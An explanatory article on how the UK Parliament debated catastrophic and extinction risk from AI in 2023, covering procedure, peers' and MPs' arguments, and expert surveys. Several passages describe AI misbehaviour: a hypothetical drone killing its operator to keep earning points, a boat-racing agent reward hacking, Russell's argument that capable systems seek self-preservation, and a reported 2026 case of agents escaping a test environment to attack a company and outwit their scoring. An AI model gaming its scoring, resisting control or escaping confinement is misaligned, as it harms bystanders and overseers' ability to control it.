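# Catastrophic and extinction risk from AI in the UK Parliament in 2023

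## Parliament, ministers and the vocabulary of AI danger in 2023

In 2023 members of the UK Parliament began to discuss whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill people on a vast scale or cause human extinction. They did so in both the elected House of Commons and the House of Lords, whose members are mostly appointed and include Crossbenchers, who belong to no party. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government began using similar language in the same months. In March it published a policy paper that promised a "pro-innovation" approach to AI, and in November it hosted an international summit on the safety of the most capable systems.

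Members expressed their views in speeches, questions and committee reports, none of which could bind a minister. The record therefore consists mostly of statements, and members used some of the most important terms loosely.

### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Extinction risk is narrower: it is the risk that every human dies. If people survived but permanently lost control of their future, that would be an existential disaster but not extinction. Catastrophic risk covers mass death, or damage on the scale of a pandemic, that stops short of extinction. An engineered disease that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential if the survivors rebuilt.

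Evidence for one of these does not establish the next. Someone who shows that an AI system could help a terrorist make a pathogen has identified a route to catastrophe, but would need to show several more steps to reach extinction. Refuting the case for extinction, in turn, does not rule out the danger from the pathogen.

Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer and former Defence Secretary, showed how the meanings can blur in the Lords debate of 24 July 2023. "Like climate change, AI is a potentially existential risk," he said, according to the official record reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023). On the strict definition, that is a claim about the end of humanity's prospects. But few people who worry about climate change expect it to kill every human, so the comparison suggests a lesser catastrophe. He then asked the minister about lines of accountability in Whitehall, the use of AI in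 policing and in the pursuit of benefit fraud, and public trust in AI-enabled weapons, all of which would matter even without a risk of extinction. He probably meant a grave danger that affects every government department, since he made that point when he repeated the climate comparison. But a listener could have thought he was warning of human extinction.

The House of Lords Library (2023) briefing for the same debate was not much more precise. It reproduced a list of fifteen AI risks from an article by the futurist Bernard Marr on the Forbes website, with existential risks in last place, after the loss of human connection and the spread of misinformation. The entry concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI) "that surpasses human intelligence". But AGI ordinarily means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, and the briefing had defined it in much the same way a few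 pages earlier. AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field is called superintelligence, and the classic arguments about extinction depend on it.

The terms "present harms" and "frontier AI" also recur in the debates. Present harms are the damage AI was already doing in 2023, such as biased decisions, surveillance and fraud. "Frontier AI" was the government's term that year for the most capable general-purpose models.

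### How members could question ministers

The Commons debate of 29 June 2023 was a backbench debate, meaning that an MP outside the government and the opposition front bench had requested it. The Backbench Business Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, can allocate 35 days to such debates in each parliamentary session, at least 27 of them in the main chamber, according to UK Parliament. MPs apply in writing and can argue their case at a weekly public meeting. As UK Parliament's *How the Backbench Business Committee works* (2012) explains, the committee then considers how topical the subject is, how many MPs are likely to take part, and whether the House has already debated it or will debate it by another route. The government decides which days the committee gets.

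Matt Warman, a Conservative who had once held part of the ministerial brief for AI, secured the June debate. His motion, according to the transcript in Streetguide's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was that the House "has considered artificial intelligence". Such a motion expresses no opinion for the government to accept or reject, so a minister only had to give a speech in reply.

Backbenchers may instead propose a motion that takes a position, but this gains them little. A member of the committee told the Commons in December 2025 that such motions do not bind the government and that MPs hardly ever vote on them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The committee asked the government to respond in writing within two months whenever the House agreed to such a motion, but the government replied that ministers preferred to set out their position in the closing speech of the debate (Backbench Business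 Committee, 2026).

In the Lords the nearest equivalent is the take-note debate, held on a neutrally worded motion "That this House takes note of" some subject. Nobody can amend the motion, and members see "neither advantage nor significance" in opposing it, according to UK Parliament's *Statements, questions and motions*, a chapter of the Lords' rulebook. The House expresses its opinion through the speeches. A minister must reply, and under the rulebook's current edition is guaranteed at least 20 minutes in a time-limited debate of two hours or more, and at least 25 minutes in one of four hours or more.

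In the House of Lords, the government and the opposition parties choose the subjects for debate on their own days, while backbench peers enter a random draw, officially called a ballot. Lord Butler of Brockwell explained in 2013 that Crossbenchers discuss the choice at their group meeting and often vote on it (Parallel Parliament, *Procedure of the House*, 2013). The July 2023 debate took place on a Crossbench motion. Lord Ravensdale, the engineer who moved it, told the House that several other Crossbenchers had put forward submissions on the topic, including Baroness Kidron, Lord Harries and Lord Patel. The debate therefore reflected an interest shared by a group of peers rather than the result of a random draw.

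Oral questions are shorter. According to UK Parliament's *Checking and challenging government*, the Lords take four a day from Monday to Thursday, and a minister or spokesperson must respond to each. A question must concern something the government is responsible for, and it may not contain an opinion or a hypothesis. A peer therefore cannot properly ask a minister whether AI might kill everybody, but can ask what assessment the government has made of that possibility. The minister's first answer should be no more than 75 words, after which other members may ask supplementary questions. The Lords have resolved that ministers must give "accurate and truthful" information and be as open as possible, though an answer containing little information can still be accurate and truthful. In the Commons, departments answer in rotation and the Prime Minister answers weekly. Members of both Houses can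 also ask for written answers.

The government initiates ministerial statements. The minister chooses the subject and timing, speaks first in their own House, and then takes questions. Lords rules forbid an immediate debate on the statement. If no minister has offered a statement, a member can ask the Speaker for an urgent question in the Commons, or the Lord Speaker for a private notice question in the Lords. If the Speaker or Lord Speaker agrees that the matter is urgent enough, a minister must come to the chamber and answer.

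A select committee inquiry is slower and goes deeper. The committee, made up of members from several parties, chooses its own subject, invites written evidence and questions witnesses in public. An inquiry usually ends in a report, as the lawyer Whittaker noted in *MPs to examine regulating AI in new inquiry* when the AI inquiry opened. A committee cannot itself order ministers to attend, because they are members of one House or the other, but by convention they come. The government replies in writing to the committee's recommendations, which it is free to reject.

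The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, chaired by Greg Clark, published an interim report on AI governance on 31 August 2023. According to the publication list in UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, the government responded on 16 November, eleven weeks later and a fortnight after the summit that the committee had hoped to influence.

### What Parliament had said before 2023

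By 2023, Parliament had studied AI for some years. A Lords select committee chaired by the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones held an inquiry in 2017–18 and published its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, in April 2018. The report proposed five principles for an AI code, the last of which was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. This principle limits what people should build but doesn't address how likely a system is to escape their control. In a July 2023 speech in Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), Lord Clement-Jones said that the narrative around AI swung back and forth even more than it had during his committee's inquiry.

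The Commons had done less in its main chamber. Warman opened the June debate by calling it extraordinary that the House had never held a general debate on AI. However, Darren Jones, the Labour chair of the Business and Trade Committee, referred that afternoon to his own debate on the subject a few weeks earlier.

The Science Committee began its inquiry before the public alarm about AI. It announced the inquiry on 20 October 2022, according to UKAuthority's *Impact of AI on the public sector select committee inquiry launched*. The concerns it listed were biased algorithms, a lack of transparency and decisions that nobody could explain, according to the inquiry's own page, UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. These are present harms, and the announcement did not mention catastrophe. Written evidence was due by 25 November, a few days before the American company OpenAI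 released its chatbot ChatGPT.

Lord Ravensdale told the Lords in July that questions of existential risk had "resurfaced" with the latest language models, and that Parliament should be talking about AI "a lot more than we are".

### The events of 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October 2022 | The Science Committee opens its inquiry into AI governance |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
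| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a pause |
| March 2023 | The government publishes its White Paper on AI regulation |
| May 2023 | Downing Street refers to existential threats after Sunak meets the heads of leading AI laboratories |
| May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction |
| June 2023 | Sunak announces that Britain will host a summit on AI safety |
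| 29 June 2023 | The Commons holds its backbench debate |
| 24 July 2023 | The Lords hold their take-note debate |
| 31 August 2023 | The Science Committee publishes its interim report |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park |

Members used the White Paper as their main point of comparison that year. Under it, existing regulators would apply five principles within their own sectors: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a right to contest decisions and obtain redress. Ministers declined to put the principles into law at first, arguing that rigid requirements could hold back innovation, but they expected to give regulators a legal duty to have regard to them later. By the summer, Lord Ravensdale thought the paper was sensible but in some respects overtaken by events, and Warman said the subject had moved on since its publication.

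The House of Lords Library told peers that more than 1,000 AI experts, researchers and backers had signed the pause letter. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and engineers at Google, Meta, Microsoft and DeepMind. The letter asked laboratories to stop creating "giant" AI systems for at least six months so that researchers could study the dangers and find ways to reduce them. It mixed different vocabularies of danger, with questions about propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and finally "loss of control of our civilization". A reader could support the pause for any one of these reasons while considering the others fanciful.

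The Future of Life Institute, the campaigning organisation that coordinated the letter, also published a policy paper with demands that a legislature could take up, including compulsory outside audits of certain systems, controls on access to computing power, and liability for harm. BCS, the British professional body for computing, rejected the pause and proposed ethical guardrails instead. It predicted an "asymmetrical pause", in which careful developers would stop and bad actors would carry on. This objection is about enforcement and would hold even if the danger were real, so it gives no reason to think the danger is small.

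The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Because the statement was so short, people who disagreed about much else could sign it. It gave no probability, date or mechanism for extinction and proposed no policy. An MP or peer could cite it to show that serious people thought extinction possible, but not to explain why.

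## Members who treated human extinction as a serious possibility

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative hereditary peer, made the fullest case for taking extinction seriously, in the Lords debate of 24 July 2023. He listed some familiar dangers, including mass surveillance, election manipulation and the 300 million jobs that Goldman Sachs thought AI might eliminate, but he wanted to spend his five minutes on what could happen if people built something more intelligent than themselves.

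He said that forty years earlier, people who heard such talk would call you "a fruitcake and a Luddite", according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament. He attributed the change to a decade of progress in machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following a programmer's rules. He argued that AI systems might become better than human institutions at solving strategic problems, and might then disempower humanity with a catastrophic loss of life. In his view, researchers had made no significant progress in two decades of work on alignment (getting a system to pursue what its makers intend) and control. He compared the experts who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction to people shouting "Fire!"

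He mentioned Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who thinks it is already too late, but he took some hope from the voluntary commitments that technology companies had just made to the White House and from Ian Hogarth's appointment to lead the government's AI taskforce. He wanted outside audits, regular risk assessments and compulsory public consultation, and he opposed letting the technology giants regulate themselves.

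The case is incomplete, because a system that plans better than any government need not harm anyone unless its aims conflict with ours and it has some means of acting on them. Fairfax's point about alignment only partly fills this gap. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) presented researchers with a fuller argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell argues that the goal people give a machine may not match human values, which are hard to specify. He adds that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it finish its task. A system that ignores something people care about may therefore sacrifice it completely. Of the researchers who answered, 58% thought this problem was very important or among the most important in the field, and 18% thought it was unimportant or not real.

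### Other peers who raised the danger

Viscount Chandos, a Labour peer, made a more cautious claim. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton's view that humanity could conceivably be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence", and said that nobody should lightly dismiss the existential risk as scaremongering (Parallel Parliament). Saying that something is conceivable is a weak claim, and Chandos, who called himself an optimist by temperament, spent most of his time on regulation and fake news. He cited the growth of OpenAI's GPT models to show how fast AI was moving. The number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training, rose by 1.3 billion from the first model to the second and by 173 billion from the second to the third. That growth is rapid, but the number of parameters doesn't measure how likely a model is to escape control.

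Lord Watson of Wyre Forest, a former deputy leader of the Labour Party, went further than anyone else on timing. He defined the technological singularity as a hypothetical point at which technological advance becomes uncontrollable and irreversible, then told the House that it was "no longer hypothetical but inevitable" (Parallel Parliament). His only argument was that technology advances exponentially, but exponential growth in one measure can slow down, and even if it continues it need not lead to a loss of control. He also warned that autocrats and nihilists might infuse AI with their own intentions and destroy us, which is a different danger because people would still control the AI.

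Watson said that countries were in a prisoner's dilemma over AI, in which each does better by racing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody raced. He added that the interests of Britain, China, Russia and Iran align when they face the consequences of uncontrolled AI. If he was right, the situation is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma. A country that expected the winner of the race to die along with the losers would have good reason to stop, provided that it could trust the others to stop too. The difficulty would then be verifying that they had, which is roughly the problem that nuclear powers have faced. Watson cited sixty years of avoiding nuclear war as a precedent.

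Two others used the word "existential" in passing. Lord Bilimoria, a Crossbencher and former president of the Confederation of British Industry, listed thirteen risks in much the same order as the House of Lords Library's briefing, called the existential risk "frightening, to say the least", and then turned to jobs. Lord Browne used the word in a brief comparison with climate change. Neither argued that AI could cause extinction, so their speeches are evidence that the idea had become respectable in the House but add little to the case for it.

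### Lord Ravensdale and the economics of tail risk

Lord Ravensdale conceded that there had been "much hyperbole" about AI risk. His argument did not require extinction to be likely. He borrowed it from the economist Martin Weitzman, who had argued that the worst cases of climate change, although improbable, justified spending large sums immediately. Statisticians call such cases the tail of the distribution. Applied to AI, the reasoning runs as follows:

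1. A superintelligence might emerge, and might do irreversible harm on an enormous scale.
2. The harm would be so great that even a small chance of it outweighs many likelier harms.
3. Research and regulation today can reduce that chance.
4. The government should therefore invest now, in proportion to the risk.

An example with invented figures illustrates the second premise. Suppose AI-assisted fraud has a 50% chance of costing the country £10 billion, and an advanced system has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs £20 trillion. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of £5 billion from fraud and £20 billion from the catastrophe, so the catastrophe matters four times as much even though it will almost certainly never happen. A £1 billion research programme that cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, from 0.1% to 0.09%, would avert £2 billion of expected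 loss and be worth funding.

Weitzman considered a range of outcomes instead of two. His argument is strongest when outcomes get worse faster than they get less likely, because the worst outcomes then dominate the calculation, however improbable they are.

But this method can justify almost anything. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing £20 million trillion gives the same expected loss, £20 billion, as a 0.1% chance of losing £20 trillion, and anyone who counts the lives of all future generations can reach a figure that large. An opponent of regulation can equally claim a one-in-a-billion chance that a new AI law delays the invention that would have saved humanity from an asteroid. With no evidence for either probability, the calculation doesn't help anyone decide whether to regulate.

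Ravensdale could answer that he was not relying on probabilities of one in a billion and was not asking for much. He proposed a research body modelled on the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, and suggested putting the White Paper's five principles into law. He also supported the third premise by arguing that a government cannot effectively regulate what it does not understand. On that ground, research would be worth funding even if it showed that the danger was small.

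The first premise is the weakest. Climate scientists can estimate the chance of extreme warming from physics and records of past temperatures, and Weitzman's argument started from such estimates. Nobody has comparable data on superintelligence, so a supporter of Ravensdale has to rely on researchers' opinions to show that the chance is small but not negligible. The tail-risk argument therefore depends on how reliable those opinions are.

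### Cortés and the Aztecs

Ravensdale also drew a parallel with the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. He said that within months of Hernán Cortés's sails appearing on the horizon in 1519, a few hundred men had conquered an empire of millions. He hoped that humanity could avoid seeing its own version of those sails.

The story is a fair illustration of one possibility, since greater numbers did not protect the Aztecs from an opponent with unfamiliar capabilities, and nothing in their past had prepared them for it. But Ravensdale's history was imprecise. The Aztec empire was about ninety years old, not thousands of years old, and its capital fell in August 1521, more than two years after Cortés landed. Tens of thousands of indigenous allies, many from the rival state of Tlaxcala, fought on his side, and smallpox killed a large part of the population during the war.

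More importantly for policy, the parallel also fails because people are building AI and can test it, restrict it or decline to switch it on. The Spaniards came from outside with their own ambitions, and the Aztecs had no say in whether they sailed. Someone who shares Ravensdale's worry might reply that the corrected history is more alarming than his version, since Cortés won by recruiting local people who expected to benefit, and companies and governments also expect to benefit from AI. The Aztecs' descendants survived but lost control of their future, so the conquest is a better model for permanent disempowerment than for extinction.

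### Boarding the aircraft

Fairfax asked the House whether anyone would board an aeroplane if its engineers gave it a 5% chance of crashing. His point was that the people who build AI think it has about the same chance of destroying humanity, so humanity should not go ahead on the present terms.

This argument does not depend much on the exact number. If the engineers had exaggerated the danger a hundredfold and the true figure were one in 2,000, an airline with a thousand flights a day would still lose an aircraft every other day, and no regulator would allow it to operate. Many risk management frameworks similarly treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable", according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, although the study it describes counted a million deaths or losses of $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is far short of extinction.

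The analogy is weaker on what the passenger can do, because a nervous traveller can stay at home. If Britain declined to develop advanced AI, laboratories in the United States and China would carry on, and Britons would still share the risk. This strengthens the ethical complaint, because most of the people at risk were never asked, but it also means that Parliament could not remove Britons from the risk by acting alone. Fairfax recognised this when he called the challenge international and compared AI to a pandemic.

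The question also leaves out the reason for the journey. Someone who will die without treatment abroad might well accept a 5% chance of a crash. On average, the researchers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave a 24% chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would turn out extremely well for humanity, and a 14% chance that they would turn out extremely badly. A government could reasonably refuse that gamble for its citizens, but it would have to weigh the possible benefits it was giving up.

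Fairfax did not give a source for his 5% figure, but it matches the median answer in the survey of AI researchers that was quoted most often in 2023. Engineers, by contrast, derive an aircraft's failure rate from tests and records of earlier crashes.

### The survey behind the numbers

Another peer in the debate, Lord St John of Bletso, said he had heard on a podcast the day before that half of leading AI researchers believed there was at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI. He did not share the alarm.

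That claim comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In the summer of 2022 it wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two main machine learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) replied. One question was how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, so half the answers were 10% or higher.

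The popular version left out several details. The question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, and AI Impacts put it to a random subset of the sample, with only 162 people answering. The median answer to a broader question, about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, was 5%. These two results are inconsistent, because a disaster from one cause cannot be more likely than a disaster from any cause. AI Impacts suggested that the discrepancy might be due to chance, since different people answered each question, or to people's tendency to find a vivid, specific story more believable than a general one.

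An older question asked about outcomes that were "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Grace (2022), who led the project, explained that she added the two explicit questions because that wording seemed ambiguous in retrospect. The median answer to the older question was 5%. St John's "half" was close, since 48% of respondents answered 10% or more, but 25% answered zero.

Grace's team has repeated the survey twice since. The table gives the median answer to the broader question each time.

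| Fieldwork | Publication venues covered | Responses | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| December 2024 | 6 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 10% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the average answer in the 2023 edition was 16.2%, much higher than the median. A minority with very high estimates pulled the average up. The results of the December 2024 edition did not appear until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reported that when the team combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The claim that St John heard in 2023 therefore fits the later evidence better than the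 earlier evidence, provided the missing words about disempowerment are restored.

Low response rates may skew the results if people who fear AI are more likely to fill in a survey about it. The *Public Event* paper shows how large this effect can be. At a Harvard event on existential risk, where the audience had chosen to attend, the median answer before the discussion was between 40% and 60%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the method from October 2025, the survey's leader replied that the invitations did not mention risk and that the team paid people to take part. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among 2023 respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so people already very worried about AI cannot have produced that result by themselves.

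This is a good answer to the concern about bias, but it does little to show that the forecasts are accurate. People who have barely thought about a question are unlikely to have well-founded probabilities for it, and the same FAQ warns readers not to treat the forecasts as highly reliable. The surveys do establish that concern about extinction was not confined to a fringe in 2023, so Fairfax was right that you could now say such things without being a fruitcake.

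### The appeal to experts

Fairfax and Chandos both relied on Hinton, and Fairfax also cited Yoshua Bengio. Their argument is that Hinton and Bengio helped create the methods behind modern AI and think it could destroy humanity, and that peers who know much less should give this view a lot of weight.

Deferring to experts is reasonable when they agree and their expertise covers the question, but neither condition clearly holds for extinction from AI. Hinton and Bengio know how neural networks learn, but a forecast of extinction also depends on how companies, armies and governments will behave, and they have no special knowledge of that. Researchers also disagree with one another. In the December 2024 survey, a quarter put the danger at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more. Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that an outsider can usually trust an expert consensus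 but that this field "can't agree on anything". According to IDM, forecasters in an earlier tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%.

This disagreement counts against anyone who claims to know the probability, but it is much less of a problem for the conclusion Fairfax needed, that governments should act. If one engineer says an aircraft has a 1% chance of crashing and another says 25%, the sensible response is still to keep it on the ground while they find out who is right. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

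Fairfax weakened his case by questioning his opponents' motives. He said that people who called the warnings scaremongering were "transparently just talking their own commercial and corporate book". That may have been true of some, but the laboratory heads who signed the extinction statement he cited had commercial interests too. Warning that a product is immensely powerful can also advertise it, and strict rules can be easier for large companies to meet than for small ones. If a financial interest discredits the sceptics, it should also discredit these signatories, though this argument would not apply to academics on either side.

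The experts Fairfax cited gave earlier dates than their colleagues. He said that Hinton and Bengio thought AI might be able to disempower humanity within five to twenty years, or between 2028 and 2043. In the 2022 survey, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. Portfolio reported that this date was 2042 in the December 2024 edition. The wider field has therefore moved towards Fairfax's range, but when the team asked the same researchers about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. Because the answers shift by 56 years with the wording, they are a weak basis for any timetable.

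### Richard Ngo's forecast for 2025

Fairfax cited two parts of one prediction that people can now check. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, had given a 50:50 chance that by 2025 neural networks would, among other things, understand that they were machines and how their actions affected the world, and be able to design, code and distribute all but the most complex apps without human help.

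The prediction about apps came true for simple software. By the end of 2025, commercial coding agents could build a small web application from a written request and put it online. Larger projects still usually needed a person to correct the work, so "all but the most complex" somewhat overstates what the agents could do.

The part about understanding is harder to judge. By 2025 chatbots readily said they were neural networks, but they could have learned to say so in training without understanding it. Behaviour is better evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. About 700 of them took part, mainly to find out how the test was scoring them and to outwit it, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. Agents that do this have a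 working grasp of their situation and of what their actions can achieve, whether or not they have any inner understanding. But the attack happened more than six months after the latest date the forecast allows.

Ngo thought these things were as likely as not to happen in time, so neither result would have proved the forecast wrong. It was at least a reasonable guess about the pace of progress, and a peer who dismissed it as fantasy in 2023 would have been wrong. But the forecast was about what AI would be able to do. To argue that AI could cause extinction, Fairfax still needed Russell's argument about what a capable system would do with a badly chosen goal.

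## Members who rejected or ridiculed talk of extinction

Nobody in the two main debates of 2023 mocked another member for fearing human extinction. The peers who disagreed with Lord Fairfax were brief and polite. In the Commons debate of 29 June, no MP argued that AI might end humanity, so the sceptics there were responding to films, headlines and experts outside Parliament.

Some members used scornful language. Robin Millar, the Conservative MP for Aberconwy, rejected the idea of a "malevolent global intelligence, as the movies would have us believe" (Hansard, 2023). In the Lords, the Conservative Baroness Stowell complained of "scaremongering", and the Earl of Devon, a Crossbencher, thought much of the public debate was sensationalist because "we fear what we do not understand".

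After describing the technology leaders who signed the open letter calling for a pause, Lord Skidelsky, a Crossbencher, said he did not quite believe "the story of all those repentant Frankensteins" (Parallel Parliament has the full speech). He doubted their remorse more than the danger. He called the proposals of the letter's organisers "very sensible and very difficult", and wanted countries to cooperate to prevent "uncontrollable consequences". He objected to a pause because he thought no state would stop funding research that promised it a military advantage.

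Most of the jokes were about chatbots writing speeches. Viscount Colville opened with a paragraph by ChatGPT on the threat to journalism, then promised the rest was his own. Lord Londesborough said two chatbots had each written him a credible 500-word speech within seconds, and he wondered whether "Peerbots" with "deeper knowledge, higher productivity and lower running costs" might one day replace the House. LBC used the line in its headline, *House of Lords could be replaced by bots with 'higher productivity'* (2023). Londesborough was introducing a serious point about jobs. He thought as many as five million British workers might face the same prospect within ten years.

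In the Commons, Dawn Butler read out a letter that ChatGPT had written for a colleague, and Jo Gideon compared the Home Secretary's answer to a question about asylum seekers with the chatbot's. Millar thanked them both for winning him five pounds, because he had bet himself that at least two members would quote ChatGPT. According to Hansard, the joke was familiar enough that another MP who opened a speech by quoting ChatGPT credited Dr Luke Evans with being the first to do so openly. These jokes depended on the chatbot being surprisingly good, so they were hardly an argument that AI would stay harmless.

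### The drone that killed its operator

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23–24 May a story about a drone that killed its operator (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*). According to Verdict's *Claim that drone chose to kill its operator denied*, Hamilton said that his team had trained the drone in simulation to identify and attack anti-aircraft missiles. It earned points for destroying them, but a human operator had to approve each strike and sometimes refused. In his account, the drone killed the operator because the refusals kept it from earning points.

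None of this had happened. By 3 June the society was reporting that Hamilton "misspoke", according to a press story on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's page *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023). In his correction, copied in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*, Hamilton said it was a thought experiment from outside the military and denied that the air force had tested any weaponised AI in this way, even in simulation. He added that "we've never run that experiment, nor would we need to" to see that the outcome was plausible.

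Matt Warman told the story to the Commons nearly four weeks later. In his version, the trainers then forbade the drone to kill its controller, so it attacked the control tower instead. He called this "the stuff of nightmares" and only then said that no such experiment had taken place and that some people in the chamber might have believed it seconds earlier. He concluded that AI was already damaging public trust in technology, leaders and democracy, with elections approaching. His example doesn't quite support this, because an officer, not an AI, had started the story by describing a thought experiment badly, and other people had repeated it.

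Greg Clark, the chair of the Science Committee, cited the drone story as a reason to "keep a cool head". He said that much of the talk about AI's catastrophic potential was speculative, "the work of fiction, and certainly in advance of any known pathway" (Streetguide reproduces the debate). He was right about the drone, but the type of failure it described was well known. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI described a program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. It scored more by driving in circles and hitting the same targets repeatedly, so it never finished the race, and it rammed other boats and caught fire along the way. Researchers call this reward hacking. Clark could fairly have said that nobody had demonstrated the steps from there to a lethal drone, let alone to a catastrophe.

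Millar accepted that the story was apocryphal but thought it contained an important principle, the "human in the loop". He thought a person should guide the cycle from data to decision to action, and that this mattered more as the consequences became more serious. This is sensible advice for an army choosing how to use AI, but Hamilton's imaginary drone already had a human in the loop, and the operator's veto was what led it to attack. A human veto only provides safety if the system cannot get round it or has not learned to try.

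### Machines without motives

Millar offered the most developed technical argument that machines could not take over. He told the House that AI finds and predicts patterns but has no mind of its own: "There is no ghost in the machine." He argued that AI cannot decide to turn against humans because it "cannot have motivation of its own origin". He also said it cannot operate beyond the limits of its programs or hardware.

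He supported this with the example of a driverless car. He said a teenager who learns to drive in a few hours already knows that a falling tree or a rolling rock is dangerous, whereas an AI must learn each hazard from vast numbers of images and scenarios. He called this AI's Achilles heel. His account described many driving systems reasonably well, but it fit the language models that had prompted the debate much less well. A model trained on ordinary text could already explain why a driver should brake for a falling tree, without anyone having specifically taught it about that hazard.

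The point about motives is a good reply to the fear that AI will come to hate humanity. It does not answer Stuart Russell's argument about badly chosen goals, which requires neither hatred nor a goal that the machine set for itself. A chess program has only the goals its programmer gave it and never breaks the rules of chess, but it can still beat its programmer with moves the programmer did not foresee. A machine can therefore follow the rules and still do something that the person who wrote them did not want.

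Millar relied on this possibility himself later in the same speech, when he attacked the European Union's AI Act. He said that AI was "exceptionally good at finding loopholes in rules-based systems" and might find a way round the law. If AI can find loopholes in a law, it can also find them in its owner's instructions.

His phrase "the parameters set by its programs" is also misleading, because programmers mostly don't decide how a modern AI system behaves. They write the training procedure, which then adjusts billions of numbers that nobody can read as a set of rules. Clark described the result that afternoon as a "black box", meaning that the person running the software may not know why it recommended something.

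The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test so far of what Millar said. OpenAI's agents escaped their confinement and did real damage while trying to outwit a test that people had set up, so nobody has to believe that the agents came up with their own motives. The attack killed nobody, so we can learn little from it about the chance of extinction, but it shows that an AI can do something its makers never intended without having a will of its own.

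### The hardware argument

Millar also thought that the machines' physical limits protected us. His reasoning went as follows:

1. AI gets its speed from parallelisation, which means running many calculations at the same time on many processors.
2. Improvements from better optimisation had reached "rapidly diminishing returns" in the mid to late 2010s.
3. A tenfold increase in computing therefore requires about ten times as much hardware, or exceptional expense.
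4. So a sudden leap to general AI is very unlikely.

He spoke of central processing units, the general-purpose chips that run ordinary computers, but since about 2012 researchers have trained neural networks mainly on graphics processors and similar chips, which perform thousands of simple calculations at once. The slower improvement of ordinary processors therefore held AI back less than he implied.

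The second premise was already doubtful in 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved about every eight months the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. Laboratories were also buying more chips.

The third premise is roughly true, but companies were willing to pay. Epoch AI also estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At fourfold a year, it would grow tenfold in about twenty months and about a thousandfold over a five-year Parliament. The expense was a greater obstacle for governments. Lord Ravensdale told the Lords that the supercomputing Britain planned for 2026 would be enough for the entire state to train one model on the scale of GPT-4, four years after OpenAI had done so. Warman said that seven companies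 held 95% of the computing power for AI.

AI capability also rose. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures it by how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that a model can complete half the time. In 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from a few seconds to about an hour, and in January 2026 that growth had been faster since 2024. The tasks are done on a computer and have clear measures of success, so the results don't show that AI could run a factory or a war. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that hardware limits had nearly halted progress.

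Part of Millar's conclusion holds, because he was arguing against a *sudden* leap. Chips and data centres take time to build, which makes it less likely that an AI will become vastly more powerful overnight. The main doubt is that AI systems able to do AI research might quickly discover better methods and become more capable without any new chips. Sceptics reply that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a shortage of chips would slow automated researchers too. Nobody has settled how much it would slow them.

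AI could change too quickly for Parliament to keep up, even without an overnight leap. MPs often take years to pass a complicated law, while a technology can improve smoothly and still become ten times better in less than two years. Millar seems to have seen part of this problem, since he warned the House that AI's "ability to change will also be faster in the future".

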